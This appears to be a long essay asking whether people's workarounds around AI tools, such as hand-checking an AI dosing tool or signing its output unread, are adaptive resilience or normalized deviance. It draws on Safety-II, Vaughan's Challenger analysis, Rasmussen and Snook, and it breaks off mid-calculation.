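# Operator workarounds around AI tools as adaptive resilience or normalized deviance

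## What counts as a workaround

A workaround is a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of using a tool, made to get work done or keep it safe. Researchers have studied workarounds since at least the 1980s, mostly those involving office software and hospital equipment. People now work around AI tools by adding checks nobody asked for, skipping checks that a procedure requires, or bypassing the tool. Safety researchers have long disagreed about whether workarounds make work safer or more dangerous.

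In a hypothetical hospital, an AI tool proposes doses for patients with kidney disease, whose bodies clear many drugs slowly, so an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level. Pharmacists are required to check each proposal against the patient's record before signing it. One pharmacist does this and also recalculates the dose by hand. No rule requires the recalculation, and the hospital set her workload on the assumption that the tool does the arithmetic. Her colleague signs the proposals without reading them, because the tool was right every time he checked and the queue is long. Both depart from the procedure, and their signatures look the same in the hospital's log.

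### Definitions from research

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies, only 17 of which defined the term "workaround". They defined it as behaviour that may differ from what the organization prescribes or intends, and that gets round or temporarily fixes a hindrance in the workflow so that the person can reach a goal or reach it more easily. The hindrance may be real or only perceived, so a nurse who skips a check because they wrongly think it is pointless is still working around it.

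The second part of the definition decides most cases. Some nurses gave medication without checking the patient's identification band, and a reader could not tell from the omission alone whether this was a workaround. Debono and colleagues looked at the suggested causes and counted it as one because they found that the time the check takes was an obstacle to giving the medication.

Alter (2014) drew on a wider literature in *Theory of Workarounds*, collecting more than 300 articles from management, public administration and computing as well as medicine. He defines a workaround as any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that people make to overcome, bypass or soften whatever they think is keeping them from their goals, whether those goals are the organization's or their own. A workaround has four preconditions: an established process or practice, goals that bear on it, something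 people might see as an obstacle, and the ability to imagine and carry out an alternative.

In his theory, a person first perceives a need for a workaround, then thinks of possible ones and weighs their costs, benefits and risks, including the risk that the organization's monitoring will detect the workaround. The person either picks one and carries it out or picks none. Some consequences of a workaround affect other people's work. A workaround can be over in a minute, or it can become routine within days or weeks, and over months or years it may lead to a planned change in the official system.

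The monitoring step helps explain the case of the two pharmacists. The hospital records signatures and throughput, so a manager can see the time that the hand calculation takes and the unread signature saves, but not the calculation's benefit or the signature's risk. If people weigh workarounds roughly as Alter supposes, this hospital is encouraging unread signatures and discouraging hand calculations, probably unintentionally.

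Alter's theory is more useful for describing workarounds than for predicting them. He acknowledges that he built it to fit the examples he had found, and his search turned up no accounts of workarounds that people considered but decided against. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers on information systems and found several that cited his definition but none that had applied the theory.

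### Error, sabotage and permitted discretion

A workaround is intentional, unlike an error. A pharmacist who decides not to read a stack of proposals is using a workaround, while one who reads the stack but overlooks a proposal has made a mistake. Alter excludes mistakes for this reason, and Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found no paper that counted unintended acts as workarounds.

Some cases are hard to classify. Debono and colleagues describe nurses who use workarounds unknowingly because they have never heard of the hospital's policy. If a workaround has to be deliberate, these nurses are not making one, and the remedy is to tell them the rule. The pharmacist who has gone from reading to glancing over several months is a harder case, because he didn't decide to change on any particular day. It seems reasonable to count his glance as a workaround once he knows he is no longer reading.

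Sabotage is hard to exclude from a definition of workarounds. Alter rules out attacks by outsiders but deliberately leaves the ethics of insiders open, so his examples include doctors who choose a diagnosis code for the payment it brings. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk object that this is too broad. In their account, an organization designs a path to a goal, something blocks that path, and a workaround is another path to the same goal that leaves the block at least partly in place. In one of their papers, an employee had infected a workplace computer with viruses from his child's machine. This was not a workaround, because no designed path led to that goal. The same reasoning excludes hospital staff who looked up a congresswoman's medical records out of curiosity.

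Requiring the same goal is sensible, but whether a workaround meets that condition depends on how the goal is described. A pharmacist who signs without reading still shares the procedure's goal if it is to get the right dose to the patient on time, which he trusts the tool to supply, but not if it is to provide a second opinion on the tool. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk include among their workarounds physicians who did not review the electronic system to verify medication, which suggests that the relevant goal is that of the work as a whole. Otherwise no skipped check could count as a workaround, and skipped checks are a large part of what people study under this name.

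Permitted discretion is the last concept to distinguish from a workaround. Suppose the hospital's procedure required pharmacists to verify each dose but let them choose how. The hand calculation would then be permitted, so it would not be a workaround. In practice the line can be blurred. Alter notes that people may treat a prescribed method as a requirement or as a guideline. Two wards may therefore interpret the same document differently.

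A practice can still be a workaround when managers approve it. Managers sometimes know that a system is flawed, find it too costly to fix, and endorse the staff's way round it. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk still call this a workaround, known in the literature as a "formal" one, because the flaw remains. But if the hospital wrote the hand calculation into its procedure, the pharmacist who did it would be following the rules, and anyone who left it out would be skipping a required check.

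### Work as imagined, prescribed and done

All of these definitions need a baseline that a workaround departs from, and there is more than one candidate. Early ergonomists distinguished the work that procedures prescribe (*le travail prescrit*) from the work people actually do (*le travail réalisé*), and held that an analyst has to consider both. Steven Shorrock, a human-factors practitioner, recalls this distinction in a passage quoted in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), and adds work as people imagine it and work as they disclose it to others.

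The safety researcher Hollnagel (2017) defines "work as imagined" as what designers, managers and authorities assume happens or should happen. They base design, training and planning on these assumptions. "Work as done" is what actually happens. "Work as prescribed" lies between the two and consists of the official rules, procedures and guidelines.

Work as prescribed, work as imagined and work as disclosed can differ in ways that a simple contrast between rule and practice would miss. The hospital's procedure prescribes a reading and a signature. Its managers may well imagine more, for instance that a trained pharmacist would notice a slip in the tool's arithmetic. If so, the pharmacist who recalculates departs from the work as prescribed but does roughly the work as imagined, while her colleague departs from both. Unless someone asks further, both disclose only a signature.

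Hollnagel and Clay-Williams recommend this vocabulary because it permits a comparison "without insisting that one is right and the other is wrong". That is a good way to begin an inquiry, but the inquiry must eventually ask whether the practice is wrong, as signing without reading may be. Finding out is also difficult in practice. *The archetypes of human work* (Shorrock, 2017) describes a "messy reality" of adjustments and workarounds that are hard to prescribe or identify, and that insiders can come to find unremarkable. A manager who asks staff about their workarounds may therefore get an honest but incomplete answer.

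### Four kinds of workaround around AI tools

Alter's list of the changes a workaround may make includes adding steps, skipping steps, using different information and using different technology. These changes give four kinds of workaround for AI tools.

An informal check is a workaround that adds a verification step no procedure requires, as in the first pharmacist's case. Such checks are older than AI. Alter cites community college staff who counted by hand because they felt they had to verify the figures in their computer systems.

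Her colleague's case is a bypass, a workaround that skips or empties a verification step a procedure does require. To empty a step is to go through its motions without its substance, as he does when he signs. A close relative in Alter's collection is the group of employees who got through a compulsory computer training by hitting the return key until it ended. (The word has another meaning in some of the literature. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk use "bypass" for leaving the intended system out altogether.)

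People may also alter a tool's inputs, or rerun it until the output is acceptable. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of altered inputs at a university. The project was meant to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. The transaction log was on course to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. The insider therefore wrote a script that joined and summarised the raw records, and gave Copilot the summaries.

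Lee and colleagues use Alter's theory to analyze the episode. They argue that generative AI arrives unfinished, so a workaround of this sort completes the system and is better seen as integration than as deviation. They acknowledge that the script ran outside official governance and obscured the limits of the official tool. The argument rests on one person's account of their own project, and the paper reports no test of whether Copilot answered correctly from the summaries. It is good evidence that such workarounds occur and of how they come about, but much weaker evidence that they are beneficial.

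An altered input can correct a tool's error or defeat a safeguard. Alter mentions engineering analysts who knew that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the pipes as though they would run cold and got the right answers. He also mentions nursing-home staff whose ordering system blocked excessive doses. They entered the same drug several times until the entries added up to the full order, instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or physician. Because this defeated a safeguard, it was a bypass as well as an altered input. The same distinction applies to re-running an AI tool. A hypothetical insurance clerk might reword a query because the tool misread the claim, or because it refused the claim and she wanted an approval.

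The remaining kind is the use of an unapproved tool. In another hypothetical case, a lawyer might paste a long contract into a chatbot on her private account because the firm's approved assistant cannot handle the length. Alter reports that a hotel marketing manager paid for a private network connection himself because the company's bandwidth limits kept him from reaching customers. The university script partly fits here too, as an unofficial system alongside an official one.

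Informal checks and bypasses deserve the most attention because they change how much scrutiny an AI tool's output gets before it affects someone. Much of the danger from altered inputs and unapproved tools also depends on whether somebody competent checks the output. Informal checks increase scrutiny while bypasses reduce it, but they leave similar records, so an organization that looks only at its logs could mistake one for the other.

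Informal checks have probably been studied less than other workarounds. In Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's classification, the closest category is using an additional system alongside the prescribed one. Fewer of the papers they reviewed described this than described using a system in unintended ways or bypassing it. Researchers may be less interested in extra precautions than in skipped ones.

### The dispute

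Researchers in the Safety-II school of safety research define safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. They argue that people produce safety by adjusting how they work, so workarounds help keep a system safe. The opposing view draws on sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which a group that departs from procedure without visible harm comes to accept a risk signal as normal when it once treated that signal as a warning.

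Whether a workaround is an informal check or a bypass does not settle whether it is adaptive resilience or normalized deviance. The hand calculation may be hiding a defect in the tool that the hospital ought to report to its maker, and the colleague may be spending the minutes he saves on patients whose cases the tool handles badly. If the hospital's managers learn of both habits, they have to decide whether to write each one into the procedure, leave it alone or stop it, and they would like to decide before a patient is harmed.

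## The case for workarounds as adaptive capacity

A hospital manager who took the Safety-II view would start with the doses that turn out right and ask what the pharmacists do to make them so. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), contrasts this view with the older Safety-I approach, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. Safety-I practitioners trace an accident to a failed part, then repair it or add a barrier, and they regard people as the most variable parts. In an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety group, Hollnagel says that once people seemed failure-prone, the obvious remedies were to replace them with automation or to demand strict compliance. A hospital that installs an AI dosing tool and requires a signature on every proposal uses both remedies.

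### The argument

The Safety-II argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Procedures are always incomplete.
2. Working conditions vary in ways that nobody can fully foresee.
3. People close the gap between procedures and conditions by adjusting what they do.
4. The same adjustments produce both successes and failures.
5. An organization that removes the adjustments in order to prevent failures therefore also removes the source of its successes.

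Hollnagel and his co-authors base the first premise on the idea that modern workplaces are "intractable", meaning that people only partly know how they work, describing them takes a great many details, and they change before anyone can finish the description. Provan and colleagues (2020), including David Woods and Sidney Dekker, two of the school's best-known writers, go further in *Safety II professionals* and call plans and procedures inherently flawed. The white paper's examples are a clinical guideline for headache or asthma that runs to fifty pages or more, and health systems with over 2,000 policies technically in force. These examples show that rules can be too long to follow, not that they are incomplete, but either fault leaves staff to work out for themselves what to do.

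The second premise is the least controversial. Time, staff, materials and information may run short, as Hollnagel notes in his 2017 slides, and patients differ. An airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, but a hospital ward that is short of nurses often can't postpone a treatment.

For the third premise, Provan and colleagues claim that people, and only people, can adapt to a complex and changing world. The "only" now looks doubtful. In the slides for *When AI Agents Misbehave* (December 2025), Woods himself describes highly adaptive networks of human and software agents. The argument doesn't depend on that word, because it requires only that people's adjustments be necessary.

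Hollnagel's 2009 book on the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off describes how people make these adjustments. Being thorough means spending time and effort on preparing and checking, while being efficient means spending no more than the task seems to need. Nobody can maximize both, because time spent checking one dose is taken from the next. Most workplaces press people towards efficiency. The pharmacist who recalculates doses by hand has chosen thoroughness and accepted a longer queue, while her colleague who signs proposals unread has chosen efficiency. On this account, the two need not differ in character, and the same person might recalculate on a quiet morning and sign unread at the end of a long shift.

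Managers make the trade-off too. When the hospital left the pharmacists no time for hand calculations, it chose efficiency for them. Hollnagel and colleagues advise organizations not to favour efficiency too heavily, because people who have taken the time to prepare can act quickly later, but they don't say where the limit is.

The fourth premise follows from the trade-off. Because resources are limited, adjustments are approximate. They are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine badly. An action that ends in an accident has therefore usually gone right many times before, and an investigator who looks only for what was unusual that day may find very little.

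### From the premises to the conclusion

Hollnagel and colleagues argue that because nobody can prevent failures by eliminating variability, nobody can manage safety by constraining normal work. That conclusion is much stronger than the premises support. Even if people have to make some adjustments, they may not have to make all the ones they now make. The hospital could forbid unread signatures and leave the pharmacists' other discretion alone. Hollnagel and colleagues also contradict their conclusion elsewhere in the white paper, where they recommend dampening harmful combinations of variability and blame many bad outcomes on shortcuts that accumulate under inadequate supervision.

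"The same adjustments" in the fourth premise could mean two things. It could mean that success and failure both come from people adjusting, just as good and bad driving both come from steering. Managers could still hope to tell good adjustments from bad ones in advance. Or it could mean that nothing distinguishes good adjustments from bad ones until people know the outcome. In that case, the hospital's managers could not tell whether either pharmacist's habit was good or bad before a patient came to harm.

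Members of the school have found the stronger claim hard to maintain. Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, reviewed 61 papers on resilience, the school's word for a system's ability to adapt and keep working. Several of the papers treated resilience as a quality that safe systems have and failed ones lack, which implies a difference that someone could look for beforehand. Provan and colleagues also assume such a difference when they ask safety staff to decide which adaptations to reinforce and which to undermine.

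The weaker claim is easier to defend. It gives managers a good reason not to suppress a workaround they haven't examined, since something may depend on it, but no reason to approve of any particular workaround.

### When compliance raises the hazard

*Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems* (Slater, Nomoto and Steen, 2025) offers a way to begin sorting workarounds, using two terms from a master's thesis on airline pilots by Ankersø and Nielsen. "Selective intentional non-compliance" (SINC) is a deliberate departure from procedure by people who judge that it could improve safety. "Procedural intentional non-compliance" (PINC) is a departure for efficiency or convenience.

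Slater and colleagues' other idea is that in some situations following the prescribed action may make matters worse, although organizations commonly assume that more compliance always means less risk. They draw three overlapping circles, for work as imagined, work as done and hazardous outcomes. These situations fall in the small area where all three meet, which they call the "SINC-Avoid zone". There, a hazard is present or forming and the prescribed action no longer fits the conditions. In one of their examples, a technician at a chemical plant overrides an interlock, a device that blocks certain operations, because the prescribed response is too slow to stop a runaway reaction.

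An AI tool could bring its users into this zone. Suppose the hospital's tool proposes doses based on kidney function from each patient's latest blood test, and pharmacists must release a dose within an hour if it agrees with the patient's record. One patient had his test at six in the morning, and his kidneys have since begun to fail. In the afternoon, the proposed dose agrees with the record because both rely on the morning's result, so a pharmacist who follows the procedure exactly will release too large a dose.

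A nurse tells the pharmacist who does hand calculations that the patient has stopped passing urine, so the pharmacist holds the dose past the hour and asks for a new test. On the next ward, her colleague signs proposals without reading them to clear his queue. Both have departed from procedure, she for safety and he for convenience, but the log records only hers, as a late release.

However, a worker's motive doesn't determine whether the situation calls for a workaround. If the pharmacist had misheard the nurse, she would have meant well but acted outside the zone, delaying a dose that the patient needed. Her colleague might put off a release until after lunch and protect a patient by accident. Workers can't directly observe that compliance has become dangerous, so they have to judge. The case for letting them depart from procedure depends on how often they judge correctly, which Slater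 and colleagues don't establish. Their paper is conceptual, and its main evidence is Ankersø and Nielsen's survey of 39 pilots, who reported on their own decisions.

They do pass on the thesis's warning that departures made for safety may turn into convenient habits if the organization neither acknowledges nor learns from them. After several patients like this one, the pharmacist might decide that the record is usually out of date and stop comparing proposals with it. She would still believe she was acting for safety, but she would have dropped a required check.

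### Objections and replies

People who praise a workaround have usually seen it succeed, so their argument may be based only on the adaptations that worked. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate their case with a failure rate of one in 10,000 and ask what explains the other 9,999 outcomes. Adjustments may explain them, but so may good equipment or compliance with procedure. Suppose the dosing tool is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, and one in ten of those errors causes noticeable harm. The colleague who signs 200 proposals a week without reading them would then cause noticeable harm about once every 50 weeks. For most of a year, his record might look like evidence of good judgement, although the tool had produced all his successes.

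Defenders of Safety-II reply that they also study near misses, accidents and disasters. *What Safety-II Isn’t* describes the idea that they study only successes as perhaps the most common misconception about the approach. Hollnagel and colleagues tell practitioners to stay alert to possible failure and to guard against confirmation bias. Slater and colleagues add that official records are also biased, because organizations rarely document departures from procedure that prevented harm and often harshly judge those that failed. Both biases are probably real. Advice to study all outcomes is not enough to correct for them, because that would require comparing similar cases with and without the workaround.

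The lack of comparisons is part of a wider complaint. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, calls the school's main tenets untested propositions. He knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that they improve safety or reduce injuries. He also argues that the school has no practical methods of its own for improving safety and falls back on traditional ones to solve actual problems. He describes the article as a position paper, so its claim about the absence of evidence doesn't rest on a systematic search.

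*Resilient Health Care* (Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues, 2020) is a systematic review, limited to health care, that found 36 studies. Researchers in this field do have methods. In one, the functional resonance analysis method, an analyst lists the functions that a piece of work depends on, notes how each can vary, and looks for variations that might reinforce one another. One study tested whether this method could help align a clinical guideline with work as done. Cooper knew of the method and could fairly answer that describing work does not in itself make it safer. Most of the 36 studies were qualitative, and the review concluded that researchers had yet to develop and test interventions and that no gold standard existed. It therefore partly answers his complaint about methods but hardly addresses his complaint about evidence.

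The traditional approach can be criticized on similar grounds, because Provan and colleagues report no compelling evidence that safety professionals, who mostly work by central control, improve their organizations' safety. If they are right, results have not settled which approach is better, and a hospital that chooses between them is relying largely on argument.

Engineers have a different objection. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She is a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and knows the school well, having edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods. The newer version, *Safety III* (2026), presents Safety-II as the opposite of the systems engineering approach. Its example of what engineering can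 do is radiation therapy, where specialists have successfully applied safety engineering to treatment planning and delivery protocols as well as to the machine that emits the radiation.

If engineers can design that much of a clinical process to be safe, many workarounds are repairs to a poor design, and it would be better to improve the design. In the kidney case, the hospital could have the tool withhold a proposal whenever the latest blood test is too old, so that nobody has to depend on a nurse's remark reaching the right pharmacist.

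Hollnagel and colleagues concede part of this. They say that well-engineered systems, such as those in aviation, mining and manufacturing, need few adjustments, but they consider health care too intractable to be one of them. The two kinds of system are hard to separate even within aviation. A white paper on air traffic management, also called *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, includes air traffic management among the systems whose performance must be variable and flexible.

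Their stronger reply comes from Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer can't think how to automate. New automation can also create new work. Woods's slides cite a 2025 re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automated systems can interfere with the flight crew's work. If the dosing tool withheld proposals based on old tests, the pharmacists would no longer have to watch for them, but they would need a way to treat an urgent patient whose new test was late.

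Leveson's objection and this reply apply to different workarounds. When a gap between procedure and conditions keeps recurring and people can describe it, engineers can probably close it. A workaround that has lasted for months is a sign that nobody has asked them to. Staff still have to deal with the gaps that nobody has described yet.

Relying on staff in this way raises a question of fairness. Bergström and colleagues worry that the idea of resilience serves mainly to load the remaining risks of complex systems "onto the backs of the individual". In theory, resilience belongs to the whole system, but of the papers they reviewed, 19 located it in front-line staff, 16 in teams or management, and only 11 in the connections between levels of the organization. Others were unclear about where it lay. They also discuss sea-fishing researchers who acknowledged that the safest response to borderline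 weather would be to stop fishing, while the resilient response was to carry on and develop the skills to survive. They fear, too, that investigators will use resilience the way they have used "human error", and blame people after an accident for failing to adapt.

Iflaifel and colleagues reply that resilient health care is concerned with what enables teams and organizations to adapt, not with how well individuals cope. This is a fair statement of the theory, but Bergström and colleagues were describing a gap between the theory and the research, and restating the theory doesn't close that gap.

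Provan and colleagues give a more useful answer, because they assign duties to the organization. It should keep people and equipment in reserve, reduce conflicts between production and safety, and give up some production when operations come too close to the limit. Safety staff should have the authority to obtain extra resources for a unit that needs them. By this standard, a hospital that learned of the hand calculation and wanted it to continue would have to give the pharmacist time to do it. If it praised her resilience but left her workload unchanged, it would be doing what Bergström and colleagues fear.

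### How adaptation fails

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, the resilience engineers Woods and Branlat describe three ways adaptation goes wrong, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. All three could occur among the hospital's pharmacists, and would affect the careful pharmacist as well as her colleague.

The first pattern is decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as one disturbance follows another. The hand calculation might work well in ordinary weeks and hide how often the tool is wrong. During an influenza outbreak, more of the patients are unusual, so the calculation is needed most, but the queue also doubles and the pharmacist has to give it up. Managers who had seen only good results would have little warning. An organization that depends on an informal check therefore needs to know how much extra work people can take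 on before they abandon it.

In the second pattern, people work at cross-purposes, each acting in a way that makes sense locally but does harm overall. The pharmacist corrects a wrong dose and moves on to the next patient. Her patients are safer, but the hospital sees only that the tool's doses are nearly always right when they reach a ward. The hospital might then reasonably extend the tool to a clinic where nobody recalculates the doses. The harm would come from her not reporting the correction, and a short report to the hospital and the tool's maker would prevent most of it.

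The third pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviours, when a system relies too heavily on what worked before. Suppose the pharmacist began recalculating doses because an early version of the tool made arithmetic errors. An update fixes these, but the new version sometimes reads the wrong weight from the record. She takes the weight from the tool's display, so her calculation now always matches the tool's. She is as diligent as before, and more confident because the results agree, but her check no longer catches the tool's errors.

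In this last case, a long run of good results has become a reason to stop looking, as happens in the normalization of deviance. To guard against this, Provan and colleagues want safety staff to observe the same front-line work repeatedly, so they can notice when it changes and look into whether deviance is becoming normal.

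## The case for workarounds as normalized deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986 with seven people aboard. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. This contradicted a common explanation that NASA managers, under pressure to launch, had knowingly overridden engineers' objections. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that nobody had broken a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk.

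The people in her case were mostly following NASA's procedures, so it shows that a practice can be official and still become steadily more dangerous. Though it may seem an odd case to bring against workarounds, it matters to any manager thinking of making one official.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Two solid-fuel rockets helped lift the shuttle off the pad. They came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping at the joints. The joints were meant never to fail, and the engineers had not planned for the damage they began to find on the rings.

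Vaughan describes a cycle in which engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring more than the design allowed, looked for the cause, dealt with it as well as they could, and concluded that the joint would hold. Once the shuttle had flown again and returned, they judged the next damage against the damage they had already seen, not against the original goal. When they found worse erosion, they repeated the analysis from the new baseline. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that one of their repairs was a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. Because the repairs seemed to work, NASA came to view the O-rings as an acceptable risk.

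Managers formally recorded this acceptance by signing "criticality 1 waivers". A waiver is official permission to fly although a part doesn't meet its requirement, and "criticality 1" marks a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page of teaching material on safety, says that NASA's staff went far beyond what their own basic safety rules allowed. This is compatible with Vaughan's account, because the joints broke the design requirement but the people who allowed this followed the procedure for doing so. Vaughan told Discover Magazine, in *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, that these people had come to believe it would be safe to fly if they did everything possible and followed all the rules.

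The limits also became vaguer. Each joint had a second O-ring behind the first, and Geraghty writes in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* that because people trusted this backup, a ban on launching below 53°F (12°C) weakened into the remark that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". The remark set no minimum temperature, so people could argue about it indefinitely. Before the last launch, on an unusually cold day, engineers warned about the temperature but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. By then the people who wanted to wait had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas the original goal would have required someone to show that it was safe.

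The hospital with the AI dosing tool could do the same thing without either pharmacist departing from procedure. Suppose the hospital requires the tool's doses to be within 5% of a reference value, and one dose is 8% above it. A safety committee reviews the case, notes that the patient was not harmed, and records an exception. After a few more such cases, each recorded in its minutes, the committee treats an 8% error as ordinary and meets only when a dose is off by 12%.

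Suppose a hospital's managers learn that one pharmacist signs an AI tool's proposals unread, see that nothing has gone wrong, and rewrite the procedure so that pharmacists need to read only the proposals the tool flags. His habit is then no longer a bypass, but his patients get the same scrutiny as before. The change may be a good one if the hospital has tested how well the tool flags its own errors. If the managers relied only on the fact that nothing had gone wrong, they repeated NASA's mistake with the space shuttle's O-rings, when it accepted O-ring damage because earlier flights had returned safely.

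### An interval that grew eightfold

Although Dekker belongs to the Safety-II school, he wrote one of the clearest accounts of drift, the gradual movement of practice toward the limit of safe operation. His example in *Why we need new accident models* is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000. The large screw and nut that held the horizontal part of the tail in position had worn out, and without them the pilots could not control the plane.

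In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing this assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, then rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the airline began scheduling the job every eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours for its aircraft. No extension after 1985 lengthened the interval by more than about 60%, but the final interval was around eight times the original.

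The interval between wear checks, in which mechanics measured the play between nut and screw, also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. In 1997 mechanics measured the accident aircraft at 0.040 inch, exactly the allowable limit. The rules were unclear about what to do next, and after several shift changes and a second, lower reading, they released the plane. Nobody required them to keep the measurements, so the airline had no record that would have shown the wear increasing.

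Dekker stresses that extending the intervals broke no rule and that the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators developed the maintenance guidance using what they knew at the time. This is drift in work as prescribed. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled job, so work as done may have drifted further. Mechanics often did the greasing outdoors at night, reaching through two small panels that barely admitted one hand. They had no reason to report these conditions as an incident because they worked in them all the time.

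### Migration toward the boundary

Vaughan explains how a group can misread evidence of danger, while the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers an explanation that doesn't require any misreading. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically beyond the first, and the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, where accidents begin.

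Inside this space, people vary how they work from day to day as conditions change and as they try things out. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. On their own, they would have no consistent direction. But management pushes work away from economic failure, and workers prefer whatever takes less effort. These pressures determine which variations last, and they tend to move work toward the remaining boundary.

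Safety engineers usually protect a hazardous process with several defences, so that one can fail without harm. Rasmussen points out that breaching one of these defences has no visible effect. How far a person can safely go therefore depends on which other defences people elsewhere have already breached, which the person usually can't see. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who designed the ship, loaded the trucks, counted the passengers, set the timetable and ran the docking each made decisions that saved time or money in their own part of the work, and together those decisions left the ferry in a state where one ordinary lapse could sink it.

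The hospital pharmacist may sign without reading because a nurse will check the dose before giving it, and the nurse may check less closely because a pharmacist has signed. Each has some reason to rely on the other, but a month in which both relax could look the same as a month in which neither does.

Rasmussen writes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by working strictly according to them. After an accident, investigators will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. Like Safety-II, he does not treat a departure from procedure as a sign of danger in itself. Unlike Safety-II, he expects ordinary adjustments to tend toward a smaller safety margin.

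He also doubts the usual remedies. If engineers widen the margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency only while they last. He prefers to find the boundary, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping there. The hospital might, for instance, show each pharmacist how often the tool was wrong that month and for which kinds of patient.

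### Practical drift

In April 1994 two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. In a book on the accident, Snook introduced the term "practical drift" for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes practical drift in four stages. Designers write rules for the worst case and tie an organization's units closely together. The units follow these rules at first, but find that much of what the rules demand is unnecessary on an ordinary day. Each unit then settles into its own more practical routine, which works well, often for years, because on most days the units don't depend on one another very much. Eventually something happens that makes them depend on one another completely, and each unit assumes that the others are following the written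 procedure, although it no longer does so itself.

Leveson, Allen and Storey describe two such mismatches over Iraq in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Standing orders required fighters to sweep the area before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters flew there so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency meant for the journey to the area instead of changing to the one used inside it. The commander later testified that his staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer anti-jamming radios. Staying on that frequency was an approved departure from the general procedure, made for the sake of safety, but it made the helicopters harder to identify.

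In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, the computer scientist Ladkin (2025) calls Snook's causal reasoning hopeless and complains that Snook used Rasmussen's idea of migration without crediting it. The second complaint has some force, since both Rasmussen and Snook describe people adjusting their work until it no longer matches the design. But in Rasmussen's account, accidents happen because work has come too close to a limit, while in Snook's, each unit's routine may be safe until it meets another unit's. Vaughan's account differs from both because practice and procedure need not separate at all, since the procedure changes along with what the group takes a warning to mean.

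A hospital would need different evidence to detect each of these. It could detect normalized deviance by comparing the error it accepts today with the limit it first set. It could detect migration by looking at all the checks together to see whether staff spend less time on each one. Practical drift is harder to find from inside one department. If pharmacists have stopped comparing the patient's weight with the chart because they think nurses enter it fresh each day, somebody has to ask the nurses whether they do.

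### The argument against workarounds

All three accounts support an argument that applies to workarounds, although none of them is only about workarounds:

1. People who give up part of a safety margin usually suffer no harm, because other defences remain or because the hazard is rare.
2. They take the absence of harm as evidence that the margin was unnecessary.
3. The reduced margin becomes the baseline for the next reduction.
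4. Pressure to save time and money makes further reductions more likely than restorations.
5. Practice therefore moves toward the limit of safe operation, and those involved are unlikely to notice before they cross it.

A bypass fits this description easily. The pharmacist who signs without reading began by glancing at simple cases, and each week without an incident made the next category of patient seem simple too. Informal checks fit less obviously, since the pharmacist who recalculates doses has added a safety margin. *Organisational Amnesia* (Berman and Wright, 2015), which is about industries with major hazards, nevertheless connects such checks with drift. Its example is a worker who tests that a machine is electrically isolated even though it is already tagged as isolated. People adopt such habits through experience, perhaps after a near miss. The habit is evidence that something has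 changed, but its success hides what changed. Berman and Wright suggest that the number of these accommodations could serve as a measure of drift.

If this view is right, the hospital has a reason to ask the pharmacist why she recalculates doses, but not to stop her. If she stopped, any wrong doses would reach patients, and the hospital would still not know what had changed.

### How much an uneventful record proves

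The step from "nothing happened" to "it is safe" carries most of the argument, and a short calculation shows how weak it usually is. Suppose that skipping a check leads to harm with the same probability *p* every time, and that one occasion has no influence on another. The chance of *n* occasions in a row without harm is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

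*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

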